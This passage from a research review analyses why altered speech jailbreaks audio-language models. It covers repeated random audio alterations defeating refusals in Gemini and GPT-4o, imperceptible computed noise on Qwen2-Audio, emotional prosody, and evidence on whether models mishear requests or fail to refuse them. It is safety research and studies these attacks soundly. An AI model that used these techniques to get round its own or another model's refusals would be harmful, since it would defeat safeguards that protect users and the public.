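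Whisper may also represent sound differently from the models under attack. Hughes and colleagues tested the 480 alterations on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, closed models whose encoders outsiders can't inspect. The Whisper vectors in their later classifier test had 512 numbers each, the size that Whisper Base produces, while Whisper large-v3 produces 1,280. In Behringer and Brendel's tests, distances computed with large-v3 correlated more strongly with human understanding (−0.75 on Mandarin, compared with −0.58 for Base). A larger encoder might therefore have revealed differences that the smaller one didn't.

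The classifier test did not use clustering. Hughes and colleagues' random forests had an AUC of 0.68 when given only the settings of the alteration, and 0.65 when also given the Whisper encoding of the original recording.

The design of the dataset explains why less information gave a better result. Each request had as many successes as failures, so the original recording by itself carried no information about the outcome, and its 512 numbers mostly added noise for the classifier to fit. The difference may also be chance, since a test set of about 540 recordings leaves each figure uncertain by 0.04 or 0.05.

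More importantly, these classifiers never received the encoding of an altered recording. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on the altered recordings' vectors, or on their distances from a reference set.

Randomness in the models' answers could have lowered these scores. A recording counted as a success if it had worked once, but such recordings worked again only about 15% of the time on average. As a hypothetical example, if a tenth of altered recordings succeed 15% of the time and the rest succeed 1% of the time, then after one try each, the vulnerable tenth would supply 62.5% of the successes and 8.7% of the failures. Even a classifier that identified the vulnerable recordings perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.77. The true maximum is unknown, but if it is similar, 0.68 is a less weak result than it looks. Playing each recording many times and predicting its success rate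 would give a clearer answer.

Hughes and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to describe successful and unsuccessful recordings, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarise the differences. According to the summary, the successful recordings were robotic and monotone but clear, with steady volume and no background noise. Unsuccessful recordings were more varied, and some were muffled or distorted. This doesn't suggest that the most damaged audio is the most dangerous, though a clear robotic voice could still be unusual in the training data. The descriptions are weak evidence because the researchers also found Gemini poor at judging volume, reverberation and emotion.

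### Distance and mishearing

Distance does predict one kind of failure quite well. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 speech recognition models for hallucinations, meaning transcripts unrelated to what the speaker said. Whisper large-v3, for instance, transcribed "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you." The researchers measured how far each of several datasets, such as medical consultations and business meetings, lay from LibriSpeech audiobooks:

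shift = average over layers of ‖mean vector of LibriSpeech − mean vector of the other dataset‖²

The further a dataset was from LibriSpeech, the more the hallucination rate rose (correlation 0.91). Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on 0.3% of LibriSpeech recordings, 4.5% of medical consultations and 15.8% of recordings made in homes.

But Atwany and colleagues used LibriSpeech as a stand-in for the real training data, choosing it because most recognisers now transcribe its clean recordings more accurately than people do. The measure compares each dataset with speech that recognisers already transcribe well, so a correlation with errors is less surprising than it would be for true distance from the training data. They acknowledge that some of the other datasets may have been in the models' training data. Each data point is also a whole dataset, so the correlation can't show which individual recordings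 will fail.

The link between distance and mishearing complicates any test of refusals. Recordings close to the training data might fail to get a harmful answer because the model refuses, and very distant ones because it mishears. If the successful recordings lay in between, they could have the same average distance as the failures, and a comparison of averages would miss the effect. Comparing success rates at several distances would avoid this problem.

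### From the encoder to the later layers

Cheng and colleagues examined three models from their benchmark, choosing Qwen2-Audio as an example of a robust model, MiniCPM-o-2.6 as a moderately robust one and SALMONN-7B as a vulnerable one. For each model, they used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane, to plot its vectors for original and edited recordings at the encoder and at several layers of the backbone.

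In all three encoders, the recordings grouped mainly by type of edit rather than by what the speaker said. This fits the results of *E-BATS* (2025), which compared a speech recogniser's vectors for clean and noisy speech and split the difference into a shift of the average and a change in how the vectors vary around it. Random noise shifted the average by 0.031 and changed the variation by only 0.004. Noise apparently moved most recordings in a similar direction, which would make them form a separate group.

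In Qwen2-Audio, the groups had come to reflect meaning by layer 8, and by layer 31 edited and original recordings were mostly mixed together. In MiniCPM-o-2.6, the same change began earlier but was still incomplete at layer 27. In SALMONN-7B, the groups still followed the type of edit at layer 31.

This suggests that unfamiliarity at the encoder is not enough to make a model fail. The edits produced distinctive vectors in Qwen2-Audio's encoder, but 19 of the 20 lowered the model's harmful-response rate on openly harmful questions, and the other raised it by 1.1 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-Audio's later layers remove the effect of the edits and that SALMONN-7B's don't.

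That explanation doesn't fit all of their own results. Three changes of intonation lowered SALMONN-7B's harmful-response rate from 31.4% to between 3.8% and 6.4%, even though its later layers kept edited recordings apart. So keeping them apart can't be enough to cause harmful answers, unless the model failed to understand these recordings. And if Qwen2-Audio's layers had removed the edits completely, its rate should have stayed the same, but it usually fell by several points.

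Qwen2-Audio is not robust to every change in a voice either. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) found that it gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 requests in a neutral voice, but to as many as 38 when the same voice spoke the same words with strong emotion.

The plots also don't show whether the edited recordings were unlike the models' training data, because they compare those recordings only with the originals. If Qwen2-Audio had been trained on similar edits and SALMONN-7B hadn't, the OOD hypothesis could be right about both models, and the plots would look the same.

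### What a t-SNE plot leaves out

Like UMAP, t-SNE preserves neighbours better than distances. It turns the distances between vectors into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane to match those probabilities as closely as it can. Groups that are far enough apart in the data show up as groups in the plot. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a plot with perfectly separated groups can also come from data in which the groups are barely separate.

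This is because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged. Suppose squared distances are 1 within a group and 9 between groups, so points in different groups are three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109. Points in different groups are now only about 4% further apart than points in the same group, but t-SNE can produce the same plot.

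Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and found that in practice it often places distant outliers inside ordinary groups. This is a serious limitation here because the OOD hypothesis is about how far a recording lies from everything else. They also showed that tiny changes in the data can produce very different plots, so a change from one layer's plot to the next may exaggerate a small change in the vectors.

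The plots by Cheng and colleagues are still a useful lead, since the pattern develops gradually over several layers and differs between the models. Confirming it would require using the full vectors to compare, at every layer, the distance between each edited recording and its original with the distance between two unrelated originals.

### Testing the representations directly

A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, avoids the distortions of a plot. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at every layer of six audio-language models, including Qwen2-Audio and the newer Gemma 4 E4B. The probes separated harmful requests that had received unsafe answers from harmless requests increasingly well in the middle and late layers, while the probability that the model would begin a refusal stayed near zero.

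The requests that broke these models therefore remained distinguishable from harmless ones, whereas strange audio that scrambled the representation might have made them hard to tell apart. But many of them relied on tricks of wording or on several speakers, not on altered sound. The probe could also have picked up on the voice or the length of the recording, rather than harmfulness, if the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections.

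Speech recognisers can also contain information that an input is unusual without becoming more cautious in their output. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a simple classifier could separate speech from other sounds using the vectors in Whisper's decoder, even though Whisper wrote confident transcripts for both.

Aparin and colleagues changed the vectors themselves, steering the encoder of Whisper large-v3 away from features linked to hallucination. This reduced the share of non-speech recordings that produced invented text from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. The audio stayed the same and only the representation changed, so this is much stronger evidence of a cause than a plot or a correlation. However, they chose the direction of the change to reduce hallucination, not to bring the vectors closer to the training data, so the result doesn't show that distance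 caused the hallucinations.

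## Could chance or sensitivity to tiny changes explain the failures?

Chance and sensitivity to small changes can explain much of why altered audio gets harmful answers, and neither explanation requires the audio to be unfamiliar. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that almost always refuses a request may still answer it if someone asks often enough. Models can also respond differently to two recordings that sound the same to a person. Chance alone can't explain the results of Hughes and colleagues, because altered audio got more harmful answers than unaltered audio in the same number of tries. Sensitivity to small changes explains them better, but it is hard to separate from the out-of-distribution (OOD) hypothesis, because one theory holds that small changes cause models to fail by moving inputs away from the training data.

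### How rare failures add up

A setting called temperature controls how random a model's answers are. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, then at temperature T it chooses that token with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model has only two ways to begin its answer, a refusal with a score of 5 and a harmful reply with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it begins the harmful reply 1.8% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it almost always begins the refusal.

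If each try has the same chance p of getting a harmful answer, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful response on each try, the chance of at least one in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Someone who tested this model once would probably conclude that it refuses the request. Even a chance of one in 10,000 per try gives a 51% chance of at least one harmful response over 7,200 tries, the maximum that Hughes and colleagues made for each spoken request. Their high harmful-response rates are therefore compatible with models that refuse on nearly every try.

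Real requests are not all equally hard to get answered. If they were, the share of requests still unanswered would shrink by a constant factor with each try. Hughes and colleagues found slower progress, which roughly followed a power law:

−log A = a × N^(−b)

Here A is the share of requests answered at least once, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the audio results after 7,200 tries with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

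A mixture of easy and hard requests produces this kind of slow growth. Suppose half the requests have a 1% chance of being answered on each try and the other half have a 0.01% chance. After 100 tries, 32% of the requests have been answered, and after 7,200 tries, 76%. If every request had the same chance and 32% were answered after 100 tries, nearly all would be answered after 7,200.

Part of the difficulty comes from the request itself. The researchers applied the same 480 alterations to every request, so the alterations can't explain why some requests were easier than others. The requests that Gemini 1.5 Flash answered most often also tended to be the ones that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered most often (correlation 0.58 for human recordings).

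### Does a successful recording work again?

Hughes and colleagues played each successful recording to Gemini 1.5 Flash another 200 times to find out how much of its success was luck. On average, the recordings got a harmful answer again 15% of the time. The median was about 2%, so at least half rarely worked again, while a minority worked often.

This result rules out the simplest form of the chance explanation, in which every recording is equally risky. Under that explanation, recordings picked because they worked once would work again no more often than any others. If recordings differ in risk, picking the successful ones favours the riskier ones, and the expected repeat rate is

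repeat rate = average chance + (variance of the chances / average chance)

The average chance was probably far below 15%. The dataset for the researchers' classifier test contained 902 successes. If these came from a single pass of 480 alterations over 159 requests, the average was 902 / 76,320, or about 1.2%. Some recordings must therefore have been much riskier than others, but the difference could have come from easier requests rather than how the recordings sounded.

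There is little evidence that any particular alteration worked across many requests. None of the 480 worked on more than 4% of them (about six). The 902 successes average 1.9 requests per alteration, and if all 480 were equally effective, the best would work on about seven by luck alone. The settings predicted success slightly better than guessing, so the alterations were probably not exactly equal. But if unfamiliar sound weakened refusals in general, the most unusual alterations that left the words clear should have worked on many requests.

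### Altered and unaltered audio with equal tries

If random variation in the models' answers fully explained the failures, repeating the original recording would get harmful answers to as many requests as altering it. Hughes and colleagues tested this with 500 tries per request. With the speech version of GPT-4o, altered audio got harmful answers to 3 times as many requests as unaltered audio, and with Gemini 1.5 Pro, to 4.75 times as many. These models are now several generations old, but random variation doesn't fully explain their failures.

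Succeeding on more requests over many tries doesn't show that the average altered recording is more dangerous than the original. Imagine 100 requests, of which ten have a 5% chance of being answered per try in their original form and 90 have no chance. The average chance is 0.5%, but only the ten vulnerable requests will ever be answered. Now suppose that alteration leaves the average at 0.5% but spreads it evenly, so that every request has some versions that work. After 500 tries per request, about 92% of the requests will have been answered. Altered audio would then succeed on about nine times as many requests without being any riskier per try.

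This is close to the researchers' own explanation, that alterations work by adding variety to the input. It also fits the small effect that single alterations had when tried once. Comparing the average success rate per try for altered and unaltered versions of the same requests would show whether alteration also makes the models less safe on average.

The researchers also repeated their attacks at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from the answers. With altered text, the harmful-response rate fell by between 0.7% (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Repeating unaltered text at this temperature produced almost no additional harmful responses for most models, so variety in the input can largely replace randomness in the output. The rate fell more for audio attacks than for text or image attacks. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the audio systems may filter their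 input heavily, which would weaken the effect of the alterations and make the attacks depend more on randomness in the answers.

### Recordings that sound the same

Hughes and colleagues then made small changes to recordings that had worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash and measured how often they still did.

| Version of the recording | Harmful answers when repeated |
|---|---|
| The same file | 14.57% |
| The same alteration applied again | 9.66% |
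| "Please" and "thanks" added to the request | 2.45% |
| Speech 10% faster before the alteration | About a tenth of the original rate |

Applying the same alteration again produced a slightly different file because the speed-changing software has a random element. More than half of the waveform values differed a little, but the two files sounded identical. Even so, the repeat rate fell by a third. The exact size of this fall is uncertain because a few recordings accounted for most of the repeat successes.

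Some decline is expected whenever researchers select successful recordings and then change them. If the average altered recording worked about 1.2% of the time, the selected ones were unusually successful, and changed versions of them would tend to work less often. The version that sounded identical kept a little under two-thirds of the original's advantage over that average, while the faster version kept almost none. This doesn't show that speeding up speech protects a model, because the same change could make other recordings start to work.

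The acoustic version of the OOD hypothesis does not easily explain these results. Two files that sound identical have almost the same speed, pitch and signal-to-noise ratio, so they are equally unfamiliar by those measures. The 10% speed change is also hard to explain, because applying it to speech that is already fast takes the recording further from normal, which should make failure more likely as long as the words remain clear. The representation version fits the results better, because under it a barely audible change can shift the vectors that reach the backbone.

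A change that sounds small can also be large when the waveforms are compared value by value. For example, a 10% change in speed moves every later sound to a different moment, which changes nearly every value in the waveform. Slight timing differences between two versions of a file can have a similar effect.

### Computed changes and the frequency audit

A computer can also calculate changes to audio that are too small to hear but defeat a model's refusals. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) showed this with the older model SALMONN-7B.

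Chen and colleagues examined which frequencies such changes depend on. Their noise had raised Qwen2-Audio's harmful-response rate from 0.8% to 76.7%. They divided the noise into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time, leaving the speech untouched. Removing the top band lowered the rate to 5.4%, which might suggest that the weakness lies in high frequencies.

But the bands contained different amounts of energy, and a band's share almost fully predicted how much removing it mattered (rank correlation 0.95). When the researchers redrew the bands to hold equal energy, removing any one left the rate between 7% and 16%. Even with the original bands, removing a low-frequency band with about a tenth of the energy cut the rate to 24%. The noise therefore seems to work as a pattern spread over many frequencies, and removing almost any large part disrupts it.

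The loss of energy alone probably doesn't explain this. When the whole noise was turned down to lose as much energy as removing one band would, the rate stayed at 75% to 79%. But turning the noise down changes it less than removing a band does. If a band holds a share e of the energy, removing it changes the noise by √e of its original length, whereas turning everything down changes it by 1 − √(1 − e). For a band with an eighth of the energy, the changes are 35% and 6%. In a fairer test, the researchers removed the same energy from the same number of scattered pieces instead of one continuous band. Removing a continuous band did more damage, especially at low frequencies, so the arrangement of what remains also matters.

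With 16 bands of equal energy, removing one narrow band near the top of the frequency range had the largest effect and left a rate of 10%. The researchers had no matched random comparison at that resolution, so they can't say whether the band is special. Noise computed at two other strengths worked on 84% and 76% of a small set of requests while they were preparing it, but on only 32% and 40% when they ran the model afresh. They have not found the reason for the drop.

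Chance affects even these attacks. When Chen and colleagues let the model choose its words at random, the harmful-response rate in three runs ranged from 56% to 75%. With 520 requests, sampling error should be only about two percentage points per run, and the extra variation is unexplained.

The audit doesn't show whether the noise works because it is unlike the training data. It covers one attack on one 2024 model, and noise made for Qwen2-Audio did not work on a second model, LLaMA-Omni. This fits better with a weakness in how a particular network processes sound than with a sound that is strange in general. But two models can have different training data, so the OOD hypothesis is still possible.

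### Why errors in noise imply errors nearby

Failures in loud random noise and failures caused by tiny computed changes may have the same origin. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used simple geometry to argue this for image classifiers.

Treat a recording as a point in a space with one dimension for each waveform value. Somewhere in this space is a boundary between inputs that the model handles correctly and inputs that it gets wrong. Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d from the recording. Now add random noise by drawing each value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the recording across it, and that part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The error rate is therefore

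error rate = Φ(−d / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

One second of audio has 16,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of σ√16,000, or about 12.6. If the model makes an error 1% of the time under this noise, the nearest error is −σΦ⁻¹(0.01), or about 0.23, away. The model must therefore also fail on a change about 54 times smaller than the typical noise, if that change points in exactly the right direction.

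If the speech has a power of 0.02, the random noise gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3 dB. A change of length 0.23, spread over the same second, is far fainter, with a ratio of about 38 dB. The difference grows with the length of the recording. For a ten-second request, the random noise has a typical length of 40, but the nearest error is still 0.23 away.

Random changes of that size would be almost useless, because in 16,000 dimensions a random step of length 0.23 typically moves the recording only about 0.002 towards the boundary. A model can therefore resist faint random noise and still fail on faint noise computed to cause an error.

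The boundary of a real network isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements from several image classifiers. They estimated how much noise produced a 1% error rate for each image, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. For one photograph, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 and the search found an error at 0.189. For another, the formula predicted 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159. The formula was least accurate for a classifier trained to resist computed changes, whose errors were further away than predicted.

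A stronger result holds for inputs that are already noisy. If the error rate is below 50%, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of all noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(error rate) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. With the numbers above, half of the noisy recordings must be within 0.23 of a failure. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the clean original is equally close. Ford and colleagues found an exception, a classifier of handwritten digits that had become more resistant to small changes but no better at handling random noise.

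Their study also includes an image counterpart to the recordings that sounded identical. A classifier scored 57% on images with severe noise when the researchers added the noise directly, but 10% on published copies that had also been compressed. The two sets were hard for a person to tell apart, and nobody had designed the compression to fool the classifier.

The argument applies only partly to refusals. Speed and pitch changes don't add random noise to each value, and whether a model refuses depends on chance as well as on the input. The boundary could be defined as the point where a harmful answer becomes more likely than a refusal. But Ford and colleagues studied only images, and the boundary around spoken requests may have a different shape.

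If the argument does apply, sensitivity to tiny changes is partly a consequence of failures on altered audio, not a separate cause. When a model sometimes fails in noise because its training lacked noise, the geometry would imply that small changes can also make it fail, and the OOD hypothesis would explain both. But the formula works for any error rate, whatever caused the errors. A model trained on plenty of noise that still failed 1% of the time would have errors just as close to its inputs as one that failed equally often because its training lacked noise.

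### Do small changes take inputs off the manifold?

Natural images and sounds fill very little of the space of possible inputs. A second of audio can be stored as 16,000 numbers, but numbers chosen at random would almost certainly sound like hiss. A second of speech depends on relatively few factors, such as the words, the voice and the room. Researchers describe natural data as lying on or near a manifold, a thin curved surface within the larger space. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, tiny changes fool a network because they push an input off this surface, into regions the training data didn't cover.

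This is a geometric form of the OOD hypothesis. Kindermans and Staats (2022) prefer this form in *When adversarial examples are excusable* because they think the term "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to individual images. One can at least ask whether a single image could have come from the process that produced the data.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, answered that question for small images, including letters drawn by a program whose possible outputs they knew. They computed changes that fooled a classifier, then looked for the closest image that the program could have drawn. It was almost always the original, so the changes had left the manifold nearly at right angles. They also found changes that stayed on the manifold, such as a slightly different shape for a letter, but these were much harder to find. They regard the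 classifier's errors on these images as ordinary mistakes on new data, which more training data should reduce.

Kindermans and Staats ran a more demanding test. Their program drew squiggly curves, and a network had to decide whether each one crossed itself. They trained the network on 66 million images to rule out a shortage of data as the problem. They then changed the test images either by adjusting the curve itself, which keeps the image on the manifold, or by adjusting pixels freely.

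| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.75% |
| Curves adjusted, most effective size of change | 94.8% |
| Pixels adjusted, barely visible change | 12.86% |
| The same size of pixel change, after training with random noise | 92.84% |

The last row supports the off-manifold hypothesis because training with noise widens the range of familiar images to include the changed ones. The paper attributes 92% of the successful attacks to images leaving the manifold. Most of the remaining errors involved curves that people would also find hard to judge.

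However, computed changes still did more harm than random noise of the same size, even after the network had trained on much stronger noise. The two kinds of changed image were equally likely under the noise used in training, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference in harm. Noise training also became harder at higher resolution. With four times as many pixels and a change of the same size per pixel, accuracy after noise training was 88.52%.

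Other researchers have found many errors on the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) tested points on high-dimensional spheres, where every point on the surface is a legitimate example, and found mistakes using an attack that stayed on the surface. However, the task was artificial and people can't do it by eye, and Kindermans and Staats object that it has no equivalent of an imperceptible change. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that on-manifold changes caused errors more often than off-manifold ones. But it had to approximate the manifold, and an image on the approximate surface may be off the real one.

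Uncertainty about the manifold affects most of this debate, because nobody can define exactly the manifold of natural photographs. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists several earlier papers that concluded that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and notes that their experiments used synthetic data and small image collections. The manifold of natural speech is no easier to define. Microphones, rooms and compression all change a recording, so it is unclear where natural variation ends.

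### Size of the space and shape of the error region

Newer work puts less weight on whether an input has left the manifold and more on how a network divides up the space around it. In Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, the central idea is a network's perceptual manifold for a class, meaning all the inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class. The authors measured the dimension of these regions partly by the participation ratio:

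dimension = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the samples in direction i. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 3. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, it is close to 1.

For small colour photographs with 3,072 values, natural pictures of a class had a dimension of about 10, while the region that a standard classifier assigned to the class had a dimension of about 3,060. That region contained vast numbers of images that look like noise to a person, and it came close to almost every other image. In a simplified model, the squared distance from a random point to a region fell from about 500 when the region had a low dimension to about 50 when it filled every dimension. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted computed changes better. Each sample began as random noise, which may have contributed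 to the high dimensions, but this is a weaker explanation for the differences between networks.

In both this account and the OOD hypothesis, networks give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training. But in this account, an input doesn't need to be far from the training data for the network to fail, because a picture of a dog can be a tiny step from a region that the network classifies as "cat". If the same were true of refusals, a spoken request could sound ordinary and still be close to a region where the model complies.

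The number of input values also matters. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that computed changes became easier to make as image resolution rose. On one dataset, the average squared change per pixel needed to fool the classifier fell about fifteenfold from the lowest resolution to the highest. Audio also has many values, 16,000 per second, but the encoder compresses them heavily before they reach the backbone.

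Leaving the manifold may also be a side effect of an attack that works for another reason. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and can interfere with one another. Changes that exploit the overlap generally lie off the manifold because they combine features in ways that natural data doesn't, but the interference is what causes the error. The paper also holds that no single explanation covers every case.

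Researchers could test the off-manifold hypothesis for altered speech by recording people reading the same harmful requests many times, with natural differences of pace and tone, and comparing these recordings with the same number of artificially altered copies. If both sets got harmful answers to equally many requests, audio would not have to leave the manifold to cause the failures. Qian and Li's results with strongly emotional speech are some evidence that natural variation can be enough, since an angry or frightened voice is hardly off the manifold of human voices.

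## Does the model mishear the request, or understand it and fail to refuse?

When altering a recording leads to more harmful answers, the model must have understood at least the gist of the request and failed to refuse it, since mishearing alone makes harmful answers rarer. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) is the closest test of this on speech. It gave nine models matched harmless and harmful requests. Mixing two languages in a sentence made the models do worse on the harmless requests but give more harmful answers. The test changed the language, not the sound, and comparable measurements for speed, pitch and noise are largely missing.

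### Why harmful answers can peak at a mild alteration

The formula that Zhou and colleagues wrote for images separates misunderstanding from failure to refuse:

A(s) = I(s) × [1 − r(s)] × q(s)

As before, I stands for understanding the harmful intent, r for refusing once the model has understood it, and q for giving a harmful answer if it doesn't refuse. Both r and q apply only to requests the model has understood, so the formula doesn't assume that understanding and refusing are independent.

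The invented numbers below show how much each factor contributes to the rise and fall:

| Alteration | I | r | q | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 2.6% |
| Mild | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 11.5% |
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 6.0% |

Under the mild alteration, the chance of not refusing rises fivefold, while I × q falls by only about a tenth. From the mild to the strong alteration, the chance of not refusing doubles, but I × q falls by about three quarters.

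Zhou and colleagues express this balance as

A′(s) / A(s) = G − L_I − L_q

where G is the relative growth in the chance of not refusing, and L_I and L_q are the relative losses in I and q as the alteration gets slightly stronger. The rate rises while G is larger than the two losses combined, and peaks where they are equal.

Mishearing alone can't produce such a peak. If r stayed at 0.97 and q at 0.90, a drop in I from 0.95 to 0.40 would lower the rate from 2.6% to 1.1%.

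The formula also explains why a model that rarely fails can show the largest relative increase. Suppose the mild alteration again lowers r by 0.12, but from 0.50 to 0.38 instead of from 0.97 to 0.85. With the same values of I and q, the rate rises only from 42.8% to 47.4%. The chance of not refusing starts at 0.50 instead of 0.03, so the same drop in r multiplies it by much less.

A fall in the refusal rate is weaker evidence than a rise in harmful answers that a model understands a request and fails to refuse it. Researchers usually calculate the refusal rate over all requests, including those the model didn't understand. Suppose a model refuses 97% of the harmful requests it understands and 10% of those it doesn't. If it understands 95% of the requests, it refuses about 93% overall. If it understands only 40%, it refuses about 45%. The overall rate falls by about half, even though the model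 still refuses 97% of the harmful requests it understands.

### What the image experiments measured

In their shuffling experiment, Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a model recognised harm when asked to classify a request. The table shows this rate alongside their other results for two OpenAI models on MM-SafetyBench, a standard set of harmful questions about images.

| Measure | Unshuffled | Mildest shuffling | Strongest shuffling |
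|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: refused | 97.74% | 91.10% | 85.23% |
| GPT-5: average harm score, from 1 to 5 | 1.45 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5: recognised harm when asked | 5.61% | 21.64% | 15.54% |
| GPT-4o-mini: refused | 84.11% | 73.52% | 63.08% |
| GPT-4o-mini: recognised harm when asked | 38.80% | 37.64% | 34.02% |

GPT-4o-mini's results fit the formula well. Mild shuffling lowered its refusal rate by more than ten points but barely changed how often it recognised harm.

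GPT-5's recognition scores are much harder to interpret. It refused almost every unshuffled request but called only 5.61% of them harmful when asked, so the classification question can't have measured whatever made it refuse. It may have declined to classify the clearest images, which would explain both the low score and its rise under mild shuffling. The evidence that GPT-5 still understood the mildly shuffled requests is therefore mostly indirect. Its answers became more harmful, and answering a request harmfully requires some understanding of it.

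The researchers could examine the internals of only an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Under mild shuffling, its representation of the whole input stayed close to the original, but its activations matched refusal words less closely in the middle and late layers. The first measure compares the two inputs overall and doesn't specifically test whether the model recognises harmful intent.

Tests of four versions of LLaVA-v1.5, an older open model, on 168 requests suggest that the effect depends on how strongly a model refuses. One version had extra safety training and gave no harmful answers when the images were unshuffled. Mild shuffling weakened its refusals and led to some harmful answers, which were most common at a setting below the strongest. The ordinary versions refused little even without shuffling, and shuffling did not increase their harmful answers.

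Zhou and colleagues also predicted harmful answers from an automatic judge's scores for intent, awareness of harm and refusal, with an AUC of 0.983 over 2,688 LLaVA responses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores and the outcome came from the same responses, and a response that refuses can hardly also count as harmful.

The researchers stress that none of this establishes why refusal is more fragile than comprehension. Besides mismatched generalisation, they mention a smaller margin for error in refusals and a model's design as possible causes.

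Two differences limit how far these results apply to altered speech. In the refusal tests, the researchers shuffled the image but left the typed question that came with it intact, so the model always received part of the request unaltered. Altering a spoken request affects all of it, so the model may stop understanding it at a milder level of alteration. Shuffling also rearranges an image's content, whereas changing the speed or pitch of speech or adding noise keeps the words in order. Adding noise to images or compressing them is closer to how audio is altered, and both turned some of GPT-4.1's refusals into answers. The image results make a peak at mild alteration plausible for speech, but tests that varied the strength of audio alterations did not generally find one.

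### How refusals learned from text reach speech

A model can recognize the words in a request correctly and still not treat the request as harmful. For models that learned to refuse mostly from text, the first question is how well they refuse harmful requests in unaltered speech.

Peng and colleagues tested 12 mostly older models and found that, on average, they gave harmful answers to 17.0% of harmful requests in text and 21.5% in speech. The gap varied widely between models. Qwen2-Audio's rate was almost the same for text (6.9%) and speech (7.3%), but LLaMA-Omni's rose from 9.6% to 58.9%. LLaMA-Omni must have understood most of the spoken requests to answer so many of them harmfully.

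In a t-SNE plot of LLaMA-Omni's last layer, harmful and harmless typed requests formed separate groups, but spoken requests all fell into one cluster. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and harmless speech stayed apart. If the plots are accurate, which t-SNE doesn't guarantee, they suggest that LLaMA-Omni understood the words but no longer distinguished harmful spoken requests from harmless ones at its last layer.

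Peng and colleagues attribute good transfer partly to turning sound into discrete tokens. Their evidence is GLM-4-Voice, which does this and had nearly equal rates for text (18.7%) and speech (19.5%). But their paper also gives the model's speech rate as 26.4%, which would widen the gap to 7.7 percentage points. This discrepancy is large enough to explain why the paper reports two different average speech rates, 21.5% and 22.1%, and it weakens the case for discrete tokens.

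In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) investigated which part of a model its spoken refusals depend on. They used unaltered synthetic speech and paired each of 588 harmful requests with a harmless one on a related subject. To measure how strongly a model leaned towards refusing, they compared its scores for words that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry", with its scores for words that usually open a willing answer, such as "Sure". They then tested how much this measure depended on the signal separating harmful from harmless requests at each stage of processing.

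Removing that signal just past the middle of Qwen2.5-Omni's backbone lowered the lean by 7.10, from 6.85 to slightly below zero. Removing the corresponding signal at the projector, where sound enters the backbone, changed the lean by only 0.013. The other four models showed the same contrast between backbone and audio interface. Silencing the encoder's output lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's lean by 4.7, so the sound still mattered.

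The same experiment supports the idea that refusals of spoken requests come from text training. On spoken requests, a signal that Foo and Lee estimated from typed requests had 99% of the effect of one estimated from speech. The transfer was weaker in the other direction, at 73%, so the model doesn't handle typed and spoken requests identically.

These tests also showed that a model can contain clear information that a request is harmful at a layer where its refusal barely depends on that information. At an early layer, the signal separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.997), but removing it there changed the lean by only about 0.10. The early layers still matter collectively, since removing the signal from a run of early and middle layers had 85% of the effect of removing it at the most closely studied layer.

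Some of the signal may reflect wording instead of harm, because the harmless requests followed templates while the harmful ones were ordinary commands. When Foo and Lee estimated the signal with more natural harmless requests, the effect at the same layer fell from 7.10 to 1.79, but was still far larger than at the early layer. A weaker lean turned three-quarters of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

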